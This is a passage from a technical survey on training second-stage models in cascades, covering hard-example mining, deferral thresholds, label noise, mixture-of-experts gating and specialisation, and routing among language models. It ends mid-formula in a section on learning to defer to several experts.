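The last column is in effect a deferral rate, since a person would have to read the rejected digits. Boosting nearly halved this rate. The third network made more than three times as many errors as the first on the full range of digits, but it still improved the combination slightly, by about six of the 2,007 images. Under Schapire's original rule, where the third network is used only when the first two disagree, the error rate was 4.0%, slightly worse than adding the outputs of two networks.

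The experiment was also short of hard examples. *Filtering* draws fresh examples from a large supply and discards those the algorithm doesn't need. *MadaBoost*, a later boosting paper, contrasts it with boosting by subsampling, which collects a fixed set at the start. Drucker and colleagues had only a fixed set, and the first network got less than 1% of it wrong. That gave them fewer than 100 mistakes, and they needed about 4,850. They therefore made slightly shifted, rotated and stretched copies of the images and passed 153,000 of them through the first network to collect a second training set. Collecting the third set took another 195,000.

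### Face detection and hard-example mining

Viola and Jones built a face detector from a chain of 38 classifiers and trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had mistaken for faces. They collected up to 6,000 of these patches for each stage by running the partial cascade over images that contained no faces. The first stage's non-faces were random patches from such images, and every stage trained on the same set of faces.

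Each stage could then be quite weak. If a stage passes on 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the non-faces, ten such stages detect about 90% of faces and raise a false alarm on about 6 patches in a million.

This worked because any patch of an image without faces could be labelled a non-face automatically and without error, and because there were about 350 million such patches. Even so, a partial cascade that falsely accepted one patch in 100,000 would have left only about 3,500 for the next stage.

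Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier trained on all the examples that the ten stages had used. The cascade was nearly ten times faster, but stagewise training left its accuracy about the same as the single classifier's.

Hard-example mining is the general practice of training on inputs that a model handles poorly. In its older form, an engineer runs a fixed model on a large collection of examples, adds its mistakes to the training set and trains the model again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, built the search into every training step of Fast R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects by classifying thousands of candidate regions in each image. At each step, the method computes the loss on all the candidate regions of two images, about 4,000 in total,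 removes near-duplicates and updates the network on the 128 regions with the highest loss.

They also tested whether selection is necessary. Easy regions already have a low loss and barely affect the update, so training on everything should concentrate on the hard regions by itself. They trained the network on 2,048 regions per step without selecting by loss, and retuned the learning rate. On a standard set of photographs, the larger of two networks scored 67.2 with the usual sampling rules, 68.7 with the large batches and 69.9 with hard examples only. The smaller network scored 59.6, 60.4 and 62.0. Large batches alone therefore provided just over half of the total gain in the larger network and a third in the smaller one, and selection provided the rest.

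Unlike a second stage, this network still has to classify easy regions, and its training regions are chosen afresh at every step. If it begins to forget the easy regions, their loss rises and they are selected for training again. A specialist trained once on a fixed set of deferred inputs does not get easy inputs back this way.

Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2016), in *Hard-Aware Deeply Cascaded Embedding*, point out that an example is hard only relative to a particular model. A large model has a low loss on most examples and may overfit the few hard ones, while a small model has a high loss on nearly everything. They built a network with outputs at three depths to give photographs of the same car model similar embeddings. They trained the shallowest output on all pairs of photographs, and each deeper output only on pairs that had a high loss at the output before it.

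Their test measured how often a photograph's nearest neighbour showed the same car model. A network without hard-example mining scored 56.0%, one that mined its own hard pairs scored 67.6%, and the deepest output of the three-level network scored 71.4%. Joining all three outputs raised this to 73.7% but made the description three times as long. In *Not All Pixels Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the deeper layers of an image-labelling network likewise process only the regions that earlier layers have not labelled.

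Difficulty also depends on the model in a cascade. In the worked example from the first section, the second stage already gets 150 of the 200 deferred inputs right, so training it on much of the deferred set may improve it little.

### A procedure for a modern cascade

For a cascade with a confidence threshold, the steps are as follows.

1. Score the labelled data with models that did not train on it. For example, divide the data into five parts, train five copies of the first stage on four parts each, and let each copy score the part it has not seen.
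2. Pick a threshold that gives the intended deferral rate on these scores.
3. Collect the inputs below the threshold.
4. Add random inputs from the rest of the data.
5. Fine-tune the second stage on the mixture.
6. Set the threshold again, using labelled data on which neither stage trained.

In the third step, an engineer could instead collect the inputs that the first stage gets wrong, but this distorts the proportions of the labels. Suppose that 60% of blurry photographs of a certain kind show cats and 40% show foxes, and the first stage always answers "cat". Its mistakes are then all foxes, so a specialist trained on them would always answer "fox" and be right on 40% of these photographs, compared with 60% for the first stage. Schapire's half-and-half mix guards against this. Selecting inputs by low confidence avoids the problem because the rule uses only the input, so all the blurry photographs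 enter the training set and cats still make up 60% of them.

For the same reason, the specialist doesn't need the score correction that Hinton and colleagues applied after their half-and-half sampling by class.

The random inputs limit forgetting and prepare the specialist for inputs just above the old threshold. Leaving them out is risky. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a specialist on dogs alone, and it could be highly confident about photographs of anything else.

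The last step is necessary because fine-tuning changes how much accuracy the cascade gains from deferral. Suppose deferral carries a penalty of 0.1 and the first stage is right on 80% of a group of inputs. Before fine-tuning, the second stage gets 87% of them right, so the gain is 0.07 and the cascade should keep them at the first stage. Fine-tuning raises the second stage's accuracy on them to 92%, so the gain becomes 0.12 and the cascade should defer them.

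The gain may also no longer rise steadily as confidence falls. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for this. The method sorts validation inputs into equal-sized groups by the small model's confidence and measures how much higher the large model's calibrated confidence is, on average, in each group. The cascade then uses the small model for the groups where this difference is smallest, even if they are not the groups where the small model's confidence is highest. An engineer with labelled validation data can compare the two models' accuracies in each group directly.

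### Inflated scores and small training sets

The first stage is usually overconfident on its own training data because it has partly memorised the answers. Suppose it would defer 20% of new inputs but only 3% of its training data. An engineer who used it to select specialist training data from 1,000,000 of its own training examples would collect 30,000 inputs instead of 200,000. Those inputs would also poorly represent the ones the specialist will receive, because examples that stay difficult after training tend to be oddities and labelling mistakes.

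Drucker and colleagues saw this gap in their first network, which made errors on less than 1% of its training images and 4.9% of the test images. They recommended adjusting the deformed images until the network's error rate on them roughly matched its rate on unseen images. In the postal experiment, the error rate on the deformed images reached 3.2%.

The gap is not always large. *COSEE* (2024) describes a way to train early-exit networks, which are cascades inside a single network. They have output layers at several depths and stop at the first one that is confident enough. In a sentence sentiment task, inputs left the COSEE network at much the same depths in the training data as in separate development data. Comparing deferral rates on training and separate data is a quick check, but it is safer to score each part of the training data with a model that has not seen it. For a language model,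 even that may fail if the questions were in its pretraining text.

The number of deferred inputs also limits the specialist, so a better first stage leaves it less training data. From 1,000,000 examples, deferring 20% gives 200,000 training inputs, deferring 5% gives 50,000 and deferring 1% gives 10,000.

*Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) reports signs of this in networks with three exits. In the hard version of the method, deeper exits stop learning from an example once a shallower exit is confident about it. Training loss settled at about 0.62 to 0.65 for the first two exits but stalled near 0.80 for the third. The paper attributes this to "sample starvation", but the remaining examples were also harder, which by itself would keep the loss higher. A soft version, which reduces the influence of easy examples on deeper exits instead of removing them,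 avoided the stall but had a slightly higher loss at the first exit, about 0.68 to 0.70.

### Wrong labels among the hard inputs

Suppose that 2% of the 1,000,000 examples are mislabelled, and that 80% of those fall among the 20% of inputs that the first stage defers. The 200,000 deferred inputs then include 16,000 mislabelled examples, or 8%. Selecting the examples where the first stage disagrees with the label can give a much higher share of wrong labels. In the table, the first stage disagrees with the label on nine out of ten mislabelled examples, so this method would select all of those.

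| Training set | Examples | Wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Deferred inputs | 200,000 | 16,000 | 8% |
| Deferred inputs plus 200,000 random kept inputs | 400,000 | 17,000 | 4.3% |
| Errors of a first stage with 85% measured accuracy | 150,000 | 18,000 | 12% |
| Errors of a first stage with 95% measured accuracy | 50,000 | 18,000 | 36% |

The better the first stage, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are really errors in the labels.

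Whether wrong labels are concentrated among low-confidence inputs depends on how the errors arose and whether the first stage trained on them. If an annotator accidentally labels a clear photograph of a truck "cat", a first stage that has not trained on the photograph will still predict "truck" with high confidence, so the cascade won't send it to the specialist. A first stage that has trained on it will be less confident, so the cascade is more likely to defer it. Wrong labels are also concentrated among deferred inputs when annotators and the model have difficulty with the same inputs, such as similar breeds of dog.

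Test data from the same source as the training data have the same kinds of labeling errors. If 8% of the deferred test inputs are mislabeled, a specialist that always gave the true answer would score only 92% on them, and one that had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes could score higher.

Hao and colleagues also propose flagging a label as possibly wrong when two calibrated models both predict something else with high confidence. When people checked flagged ImageNet labels by hand, a larger share of the flags were correct under a stricter confidence requirement. For a specialist's training set, at least one of the two models should be larger than the first stage, because the first stage is by definition unsure about these inputs. The method will still miss wrong labels on inputs that no available model can answer confidently.

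### A moving task

The first stage and its threshold determine which inputs the specialist receives, so changing either one changes the specialist's task. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds inputs that the specialist saw in training only if they were in the random sample. Replacing the first stage is less predictable, because the new model may be unsure about entirely different inputs. In a detector with 38 stages, replacing an early stage means collecting new false alarms for every later stage.

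Some cascades deliberately change the first stage while they run. In *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a weak language model received strategies that a strong model had produced for similar earlier questions. The weak model then gave more correct answers with confidence above the threshold, and the cascade called the strong model less often. A second stage trained on the original deferred questions would gradually receive fewer of them, and the rest would be those that the strategies did not help with.

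Each change thus calls for a new round of scoring, selection and fine-tuning. A second stage trained on everything needs only a new threshold.

### When restriction helps

A stage affects the system only through the inputs that reach it, which is a reason to train it on those inputs alone. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) develops this argument for a sequence of small decision trees in front of a large opaque model. Each tree either answers or defers, and trains only on the examples that all the earlier trees deferred. The system is scored on its errors plus a penalty for using the large model. If every tree defers an input, the result is the same as sending it straight to the large model. Otherwise, the first tree that answers accounts for the whole change on that input. Each tree's improvement can therefore be measured using only the examples that reach it.

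It doesn't follow that the rest are useless for training. Let $s(x)$ be 1 for a deferred input and 0 otherwise. Training a second stage $q$ on the deferred inputs minimises

$$\sum_x P(x)\, s(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\big(-\log q(y \mid x)\big)$$

For each input $x$, the inner sum is smallest when $q(y \mid x)$ equals the true probability $P(y \mid x)$. Multiplying by $s(x)$ doesn't change where that minimum is, provided $s(x)$ is not zero. A model flexible enough to fit every input separately would therefore learn the same answers on the deferred inputs whether it trained on all the data or only the deferred data. With finite data, training only on the deferred data would lose the general features the model could learn from other examples.

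When the model has limited capacity, however, improving its answers on one input may worsen them on another. Restricting its training inputs then lets it use that capacity on the inputs that matter. The simulated groups of Mozannar and Sontag and the invented phone books of Seto and colleagues both illustrate this. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) reports a similar condition on ImageNet. Specialists trained on groups of classes did better on those classes than a generalist, but the experiments required a generalist that had not reached zero training loss, which was true of small, efficient networks. The comparison ignored the generalist's scores for classes outside the group, so the specialists did not win just by having fewer answers to choose from.

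A large model that has trained on everything may benefit less from focusing on hard inputs. Its loss on easy inputs is already close to zero, so they have little influence on its updates, and its remaining errors may come from missing information or ambiguous inputs. The object-detection results suggest that choosing hard examples still helps when each update can use only a few, so an engineer with a small fine-tuning budget may do better by using it on deferred inputs.

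Class specialists have the further advantage that their inputs share visual features they can learn, as similar dog breeds do. A set of deferred inputs may instead combine a blurry cat, a rare bird and a wrongly labelled truck, which have little in common except that one small model was uncertain about them.

### Direct comparisons are rare

The decisive experiment would fine-tune one copy of a large model on deferred inputs and another on all inputs, then score both on the same deferred test inputs. Few published experiments make this comparison, even approximately. Recent work on language-model cascades has mostly improved the first stage or the deferral rule. Some systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey add a separate classifier to judge the first answer, while one, SATER, fine-tunes the models to give shorter answers and to reject questions when their confidence is low.

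The nearest comparisons use early-exit networks. When engineers add exits to a trained network, they usually train every exit on all the data, although a deeper exit receives only the inputs that the shallower ones did not answer. *CalexNet* (2025) addresses this mismatch by keeping all the examples but weighting them in the loss to match the inputs each exit will receive. The paper presents this as the first method to correct the mismatch without retraining the rest of the network, which suggests that researchers have studied the question little.

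On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, confidence-gated training reached 91.5% accuracy when it reduced the weight of easy examples (the soft version) and 90% when it excluded them (the hard version). ClassyNet, an earlier method in which the shallow exits specialise in fixed groups of classes, reached 94%. If the exits count as 1, 2 and 3, the average test image left ClassyNet at 2.41 and the soft version at 2.38, so specialising by class was more accurate at about the same depth in this one comparison. These figures give only weak support to the 2025 paper's claim that ClassyNet relies on deeper computation.

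These exits share most of their layers, so the results may not carry over to a separate second-stage model with its own pretraining. For such a model, being trained on the task at all may matter more than whether the training data is only the deferred inputs or the complete set. In both Li's cascade for clinical trials and the Amazon cascade for product details, the large second-stage model was not trained on the task and did worse overall than the fine-tuned small model.

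To settle the matter, an experiment would need to train four versions of the second stage for the same number of steps: one on all the data, one on the deferred inputs, one on the deferred inputs plus random ones, and one on a random sample as large as the deferred set. The random sample would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having fewer examples. The test set would also have to be large, because at a deferral rate of 20%, 2 more points of accuracy on the deferred inputs add only 0.4 points to the system's accuracy. Li's test had 243 deferred questions at that rate, so a gain of 2 points would have been about five answers.

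## How does mixture-of-experts gating choose a specialist?

In a mixture of experts, the gate and the experts learn together from the same examples, so training determines which inputs each expert handles. An engineer who instead trains a specialist on a class, a subject or a set of deferred inputs decides in advance what it will handle.

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed this design in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) because a single network that learns several subtasks suffers from interference, where a weight change that helps with one subtask can make the network worse at another. With separate experts, a mistake mainly changes the weights of the expert responsible for it. The gate computes a score $x_i$ for each expert from the input, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $p_i$, as it turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

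### Cooperation, competition and credit

Earlier systems added up the experts' outputs $o_i$ in proportion to their weights and measured the squared distance from the desired output $d$:

$$E = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2$$

A loss computed on the experts' blended output makes them cooperate, because each one learns to cancel the error the others leave. For example, if the desired output is 10, expert A produces 11, expert B produces 7, and both have a weight of 0.5, the blend is 9. Because 9 is too low, training pushes both outputs up, which moves A further from 10.

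To make the experts compete, Jacobs and colleagues treated each weight as the probability of using that expert alone. The loss is then the average of the experts' separate errors:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, but the push on an expert is proportional to its weight times its error. With equal weights, the worst expert learns fastest. A third loss worked better:

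$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\| d - o_i \|^2}$$

This formula treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve. Up to a constant, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the weighted curves give to the desired output. Its gradient contains each expert's share of the credit:

$$h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\| d - o_i \|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\| d - o_j \|^2}}$$

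Training pushes the output of expert $i$ by $h_i(d - o_i)$ and its gate score by $h_i - p_i$. In the example, the credit $h_i$ is 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B.

| Loss | Push on A (output 11) | Push on B (output 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | Up 1.00 | Up 1.00 |
| Average of separate errors | Down 1.00 | Up 3.00 |
| Negative log-probability | Down 0.98 | Up 0.05 |

The gate score for A also gets an upward push of 0.48, and the score for B gets an equal downward push. On the next similar input, A starts with a larger weight, gets still more of the credit and learns more. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, report that by the end of training the gate nearly always gives one expert a weight close to 1.

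Mixture-of-experts gating groups inputs by how they relate to the right output, whereas the clustering methods described earlier group them by how similar they look. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues explain in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that one simple model should be able to capture this relation for all the inputs in a group.

The 1991 experiment classified four vowels using two resonant frequencies of the voice. Fifty speakers supplied the training data and 25 others the test data. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary. Mixtures of four and eight experts got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but took about half as many passes through the data (1,124 and 1,083, compared with 2,209 and 2,435). Some experts learned to separate one overlapping pair of vowels, and others learned to separate the other pair.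 In every run, the gate ended up giving practically zero weight to all but two or three experts.

Nowlan and Hinton found a larger benefit with ten vowels. On new speakers, the mixture got 15.1% of vowels wrong, compared with 23.3% for a single network. In another version, the experts received the frequencies and the gate received only the speaker's identity, not their sex or age. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, while the women were divided among several experts. Many experts again had negligible weights. Nowlan and Hinton thought this partly explained the good results on new speakers, because it removed unneeded parameters.

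### Running only a few experts

The 1991 systems ran every expert on every input, so they saved no compute. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a sparse version for language models, in which the gate scores all the experts but the layer runs only the $k$ with the highest scores. If $s_i$ is the score of a selected expert, its weight is

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} e^{s_j}}$$

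and every other expert has a weight of 0.

Suppose the gate gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for one token. A softmax over all four gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the layer runs only the first two experts, so the other two use no compute. It rescales the first two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and its output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

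Shazeer's gate also adds learned amounts of random noise to the scores during training. If the noise on each score had a standard deviation of 1, the expert with score 0 would outrank the expert with score 1 about 24% of the time, so the lower-scoring expert would still get some tokens to learn from.

The Switch Transformer (Google, 2021) runs only one expert per token. Rescaling would then always give that expert a weight of 1, and the gate would learn nothing from the quality of the output. The Switch Transformer avoids this by multiplying the expert's output by its original weight, 0.64 in the example.

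When $k$ is greater than 1, the training loss depends only on the blend of the selected experts' outputs. This is the cooperative arrangement rejected in the 1991 paper. Top-$k$ selection limits how many experts can cooperate on a token, but the loss doesn't require any of them to handle it alone.

### The gate and the deferral rule

A cascade decides after its first stage has answered, so it can use the confidence of that answer, whereas a gate chooses before any expert has run. The gate chooses from the representation of a single token, and it chooses again at the next mixture-of-experts layer. The credit $h_i$ in the 1991 design does depend on how well each expert answered, but computing it requires the right answer, so it is available only during training.

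The amount of compute per token is also fixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, runs 8 of the 128 experts in a layer whether the token is a comma or part of the decisive step of a proof. In the worked cascade from the first section, by contrast, an input used 1 unit of compute if the first stage kept it and 11 if the first stage deferred it. A mixture of experts saves compute by leaving most of its parameters unused on every token, but it saves the same amount on easy and hard tokens.

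A standard gate cannot reject a token either, because the weights of the selected experts sum to 1. The weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27 if the scores were 12, 11, 10 and 9, since a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. They compare the experts with one another but don't estimate how likely any of them is to be right. If all the experts are equally bad at a token, the competitive loss gives each a credit equal to its current weight, so the gate scores don't change.

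Nearly equal gating weights are therefore ambiguous, since the experts could be equally good or equally bad. As with any other language model, a mixture-of-experts model's confidence has to be estimated from its final token probabilities or another of the signals described earlier. With such a signal, the whole model can serve as one stage of a cascade.

### Keeping the experts in use

In a sparse model, an expert that gets slightly more tokens early in training improves faster, so the gate sends it still more. An expert outside the top $k$ for a token learns nothing from it, and training gives the gate no evidence of how well that expert would have done. Without a remedy, most tokens go to a small group of experts and the other experts' parameters are wasted. When training is spread over many chips, the chips with the busy experts also delay the others.

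The most common remedy is a balancing loss, added to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average weight before selection. If four experts share the tokens and the weights equally, $L$ is 1. If every token has the scores in the example and the layer runs only the top expert, $L$ is 4 × 0.64, or about 2.6. Training cannot adjust the shares $f_i$ smoothly because they are based on counts, so the loss lowers the average weight of the overloaded expert instead. A multiplier controls how strongly the loss affects training.

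Several methods balance tokens across experts without an extra loss term. Balanced assignment uses an auction algorithm to give every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Sinkhorn routing reaches approximate balance by repeatedly rescaling the table of scores. DeepSeek's V3 model uses expert bias, which adds a number to each expert's score for selection only. Training raises this number when the expert has too few tokens and lowers it when the expert has too many. In the example, biases of −0.6 for the second expert and +0.6 for the third change the selection scores to 2, 0.4, 0.6 and −1, so the layer now runs the first and third experts. Their weights still come from the original scores, 2 and 0, and are 0.88 and 0.12.

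Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, compared these four methods at Amazon on data with a known sensible division, by language. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each of the eight languages could have its own four.

For comparison, the researchers built a reference router that reserves four experts for each language. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so they trained a classifier to guess each token's language and used the reserved experts only where the classifier was right and confident. The router worked best, and beat every learned one, when it reserved experts for about half the tokens and let the gate choose freely for the rest. Forcing all tokens to follow the language division gave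 the worst results.

The researchers measured purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. They also measured utilisation, which is 1 when all experts have equal loads. If all tokens were split equally among four of the 32 experts, utilisation would be 0.125.

Results across 98 configurations depended mainly on the scope of load balancing, meaning the number of text sequences over which the method evens out the load, and little on the choice of method. If the scope is a single Thai sequence of 8,192 tokens, perfect balance sends 1,024 of its token assignments to each of the 32 experts. The same happens with every Hindi or German sequence, so every expert receives all eight languages equally. If the scope is 64 sequences, about eight of them are Thai, and four experts can take all the Thai tokens while every expert still has an equal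 load.

When balancing was applied over a single sequence, weakening it improved purity only by reducing utilisation, while balancing over larger scopes allowed both to be high. Falke and colleagues note that many public training frameworks balance only over the tokens on one device, which often holds a single sequence in large training runs.

Capping the number of tokens per expert, another common practice, undid the benefit. Tokens above the cap skip the layer. With 1,000 tokens and four experts, a cap of 1.25 times the average load would allow each expert 312 tokens. Experts specialised less under tighter caps, and the best results then came from strong balancing over small scopes.

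The finding about scope also held for a model 35 times as large, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary English-style data. Utilisation was about 0.96 at scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences, but prediction loss was lower at the larger scopes. The improvement was greatest on research papers and mathematics and smaller on general web text.

### What the experts specialise in

Eight languages in different scripts are about the easiest inputs for a gate to learn to separate. It is less clear whether experts in ordinary language models specialize in subjects people would recognize, and two studies of the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, give opposite impressions.

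In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and recorded the routing weights in three models. The top experts for different domains were nearly the same. On average, 87% of the experts in the top set for either of two domains were in the top set for both. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70.5% of the total weight across all domains.

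When the researchers blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to over a third. But they did not block an equal number of other experts for comparison. They also read the weights at the last token by default. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way in every subject, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.

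Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured how much each expert contributed to the layer's output for every token in a large collection of text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the output down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, is active only at the comparison sign in the loop of a binary search. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, each feature's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the experts that ran, apart from a constant.

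The contributions were much more concentrated than the gate's weights. In layer 30, the largest gate weight averaged 0.23, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the total contribution. A gate weight is therefore a poor measure of how much an expert contributed. For 62% of the features, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the contribution on average.

A language model, GPT-5.5, then labelled the features that each expert dominated. The table shows four experts from layer 30.

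| Theme | Share of the expert's features on the theme | Share among the other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Other experts are harder to categorize. One covers both coding algorithms and physical exercise. Of the 128 experts in the layer, 28 mainly handle computing and 20 mainly handle mathematics and reasoning, but 36 handle things other than subjects, such as punctuation, document structure and names.

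Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a similar view in *The Expert Strikes Back* after labelling hundreds of experts. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. They also warn against judging an expert by how often the gate selects it, since a selected expert may produce an output close to zero.

Neurons within experts also specialise in different kinds of text. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual neurons of six models by their contribution to text from areas such as mathematics, medicine, code and chat. Among the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples of text from the same area shared 58% to 74%, while samples from different areas shared 15% to 24%.

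The neurons for any one area were spread unevenly over many experts. Experts with unusually many neurons for an area also received 4 to 26 percentage points more of its tokens, depending on the model. This explains much of the disagreement, because an expert can serve every subject and still lean towards one or two. The evidence against broad subject specialists is strong, and the evidence for narrow ones is good in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only model Zhuo and colleagues studied.

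### Experts for law and medicine

Designers can train the gate to match an expert to a subject people recognize, such as law. Legal and biomedical English share a script and most of their vocabulary, so the gate has far fewer cues for telling them apart than it has in the language testbed. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) added experts for both subjects to two ordinary 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. In each layer they changed, they kept the original feed-forward block as a general expert and made one copy of it for each subject. The copies start out identical to the original, so the model initially gives the same answers whichever experts the gate selects.

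Before any other training, they taught the gate on 256 examples each of legal, biomedical and general text. Let $p_0$ be the weight of the general expert and $p_{\text{irr}}$ the weight of the expert for the wrong subject. The loss is

$$-\log p_0 \ \text{ for general text}, \qquad -\log(1 - p_{\text{irr}}) \ \text{ for legal or biomedical text}$$

A legal text can therefore use the legal expert, the general expert or both, and the loss penalises only use of the biomedical expert. The gate thus has something like the option to keep an input at the generalist, but it still cannot detect when both experts are wrong.

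The researchers then trained on 393,000 examples per subject, updating only the gate and that subject's expert. The gate chose correctly for 90% to 98% of the specialised inputs, compared with 43% to 70% without the early training. The table gives average test scores in each subject. "Standard method" means copying the block in the same way but starting with a random gate and training all the parameters.

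| Model and subject | Original model | Standard method | Supervised gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biomedicine | 66.2 | 51.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama, law | 60.3 | 55.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen, biomedicine | 71.2 | 69.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen, law | 66.4 | 68.6 | 72.2 |

The two methods use different gates, and the standard one also lets later training overwrite the original model. Freezing the original parameters probably accounts for much of the gain on Llama. Plain fine-tuning of the whole model did about as badly there as the standard method, while three other methods that froze the original parameters scored between 64.5 and 66.8 in biomedicine and between 60.2 and 66.1 in law, above the standard method but below the supervised gate.

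### When the same model routes differently

Top-$k$ selection is sensitive to tiny differences in the experts' scores. If the second and third experts score 1.00001 and 1.00000, a rounding error can swap them, and more than a quarter of the layer's output then comes from a different expert. An ordinary network has no such cut-off, so an equally small error changes its output only slightly.

Small rounding differences can change which experts the gate picks. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, because engineers usually generate the answers with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B through both kinds of program on answers to 2,048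 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the token probabilities from the two programs was 2.4 times as large as for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without mixture-of-experts.

The gap widened as training went on, and in several runs the model's scores fell sharply and did not recover. After 60 steps of one run, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of the tokens. Training was then adjusting experts that had not produced the answer.

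Ma and colleagues address this by recording which experts ran while the model wrote its answer and using the same ones in training. The training software still computes the weights for those experts from its own scores, so the gate can keep learning. The next table shows the best average score each run reached with and without this replay.

| Model and task | Without replay | Step of collapse | With replay |
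|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3, mathematics, eight updates per batch | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3, mathematics, one update per batch | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 |
| Base Qwen3, mathematics, one update per batch | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, software bugs | 31.8 | 90 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6 | 100 | 26.4 |

No run with replay collapsed, and replay slowed training by only about 3%. A different training algorithm also avoided collapse in the first setting, scoring 66.8, and a statistical correction for the mismatch avoided it on the base model, scoring 69.2.

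These measurements compare two programs running the same weights, so they show a mismatch in expert selection, not a change in the experts' specialisms. Specialisms seem to change mostly during pretraining. Zhou and colleagues followed three open model families through training and compared the ranking of neurons at successive checkpoints. The median correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 in later training stages. The ranking of whole experts was comparatively stable even during pretraining, so monitoring only the experts' loads would have missed most of the reorganisation within them.

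## How well do routers find the right specialist among many?

A router over whole models, unlike the gate in a mixture of experts, chooses among models that different organisations trained separately. The text of a query (a user's question or request) may not reveal which model is best at it.

### How a router picks a model

Most routers learn from a table of past results. An engineer runs every candidate model on thousands of training queries and records which answers are right. The router computes an embedding of each query to find past queries similar to a new one.

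A nearest-neighbour router uses the table directly, picking the model that got the most right among the training queries closest to the new one. If a mathematics model got 41 of the nearest 50 right and a generalist got 35, the mathematics model answers. A clustering router does most of this work in advance by grouping the training queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, test one called Avengers, which uses 64 clusters and chooses among the models by their records in each cluster.

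Other routers use a small network trained to predict each candidate model's chance of answering correctly, with a separate yes-or-no target for every model. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, warn against labelling one model as the right choice when several answered the training query correctly, because the label is then arbitrary and the router learns noise.

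Any of these methods can weigh accuracy against cost. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use the score

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_m - \lambda\,c_m$$

where $p_m$ is the predicted chance that model $m$ is right, $c_m$ is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a model with a 0.80 chance and a cost of 1 scores 0.44, while a model with a 0.70 chance and a cost of 0.2 scores 0.52. The router picks the cheaper one.

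### Learning to defer to several experts

In learning to defer, the first-stage classifier can answer an input itself or pass it to an expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule for a classifier with several experts when deferring carries no penalty. The classifier answers if its most probable class is at least as likely to be right as the best expert. Otherwise it defers to the expert most likely to be right.

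The usual way to train such a system extends the loss of Mozannar and Sontag by giving each expert its own "defer" output. The loss on one example is then

$$L = -\log q_y - \sum_{j\ \text{right}} \log q_{\perp j}$$

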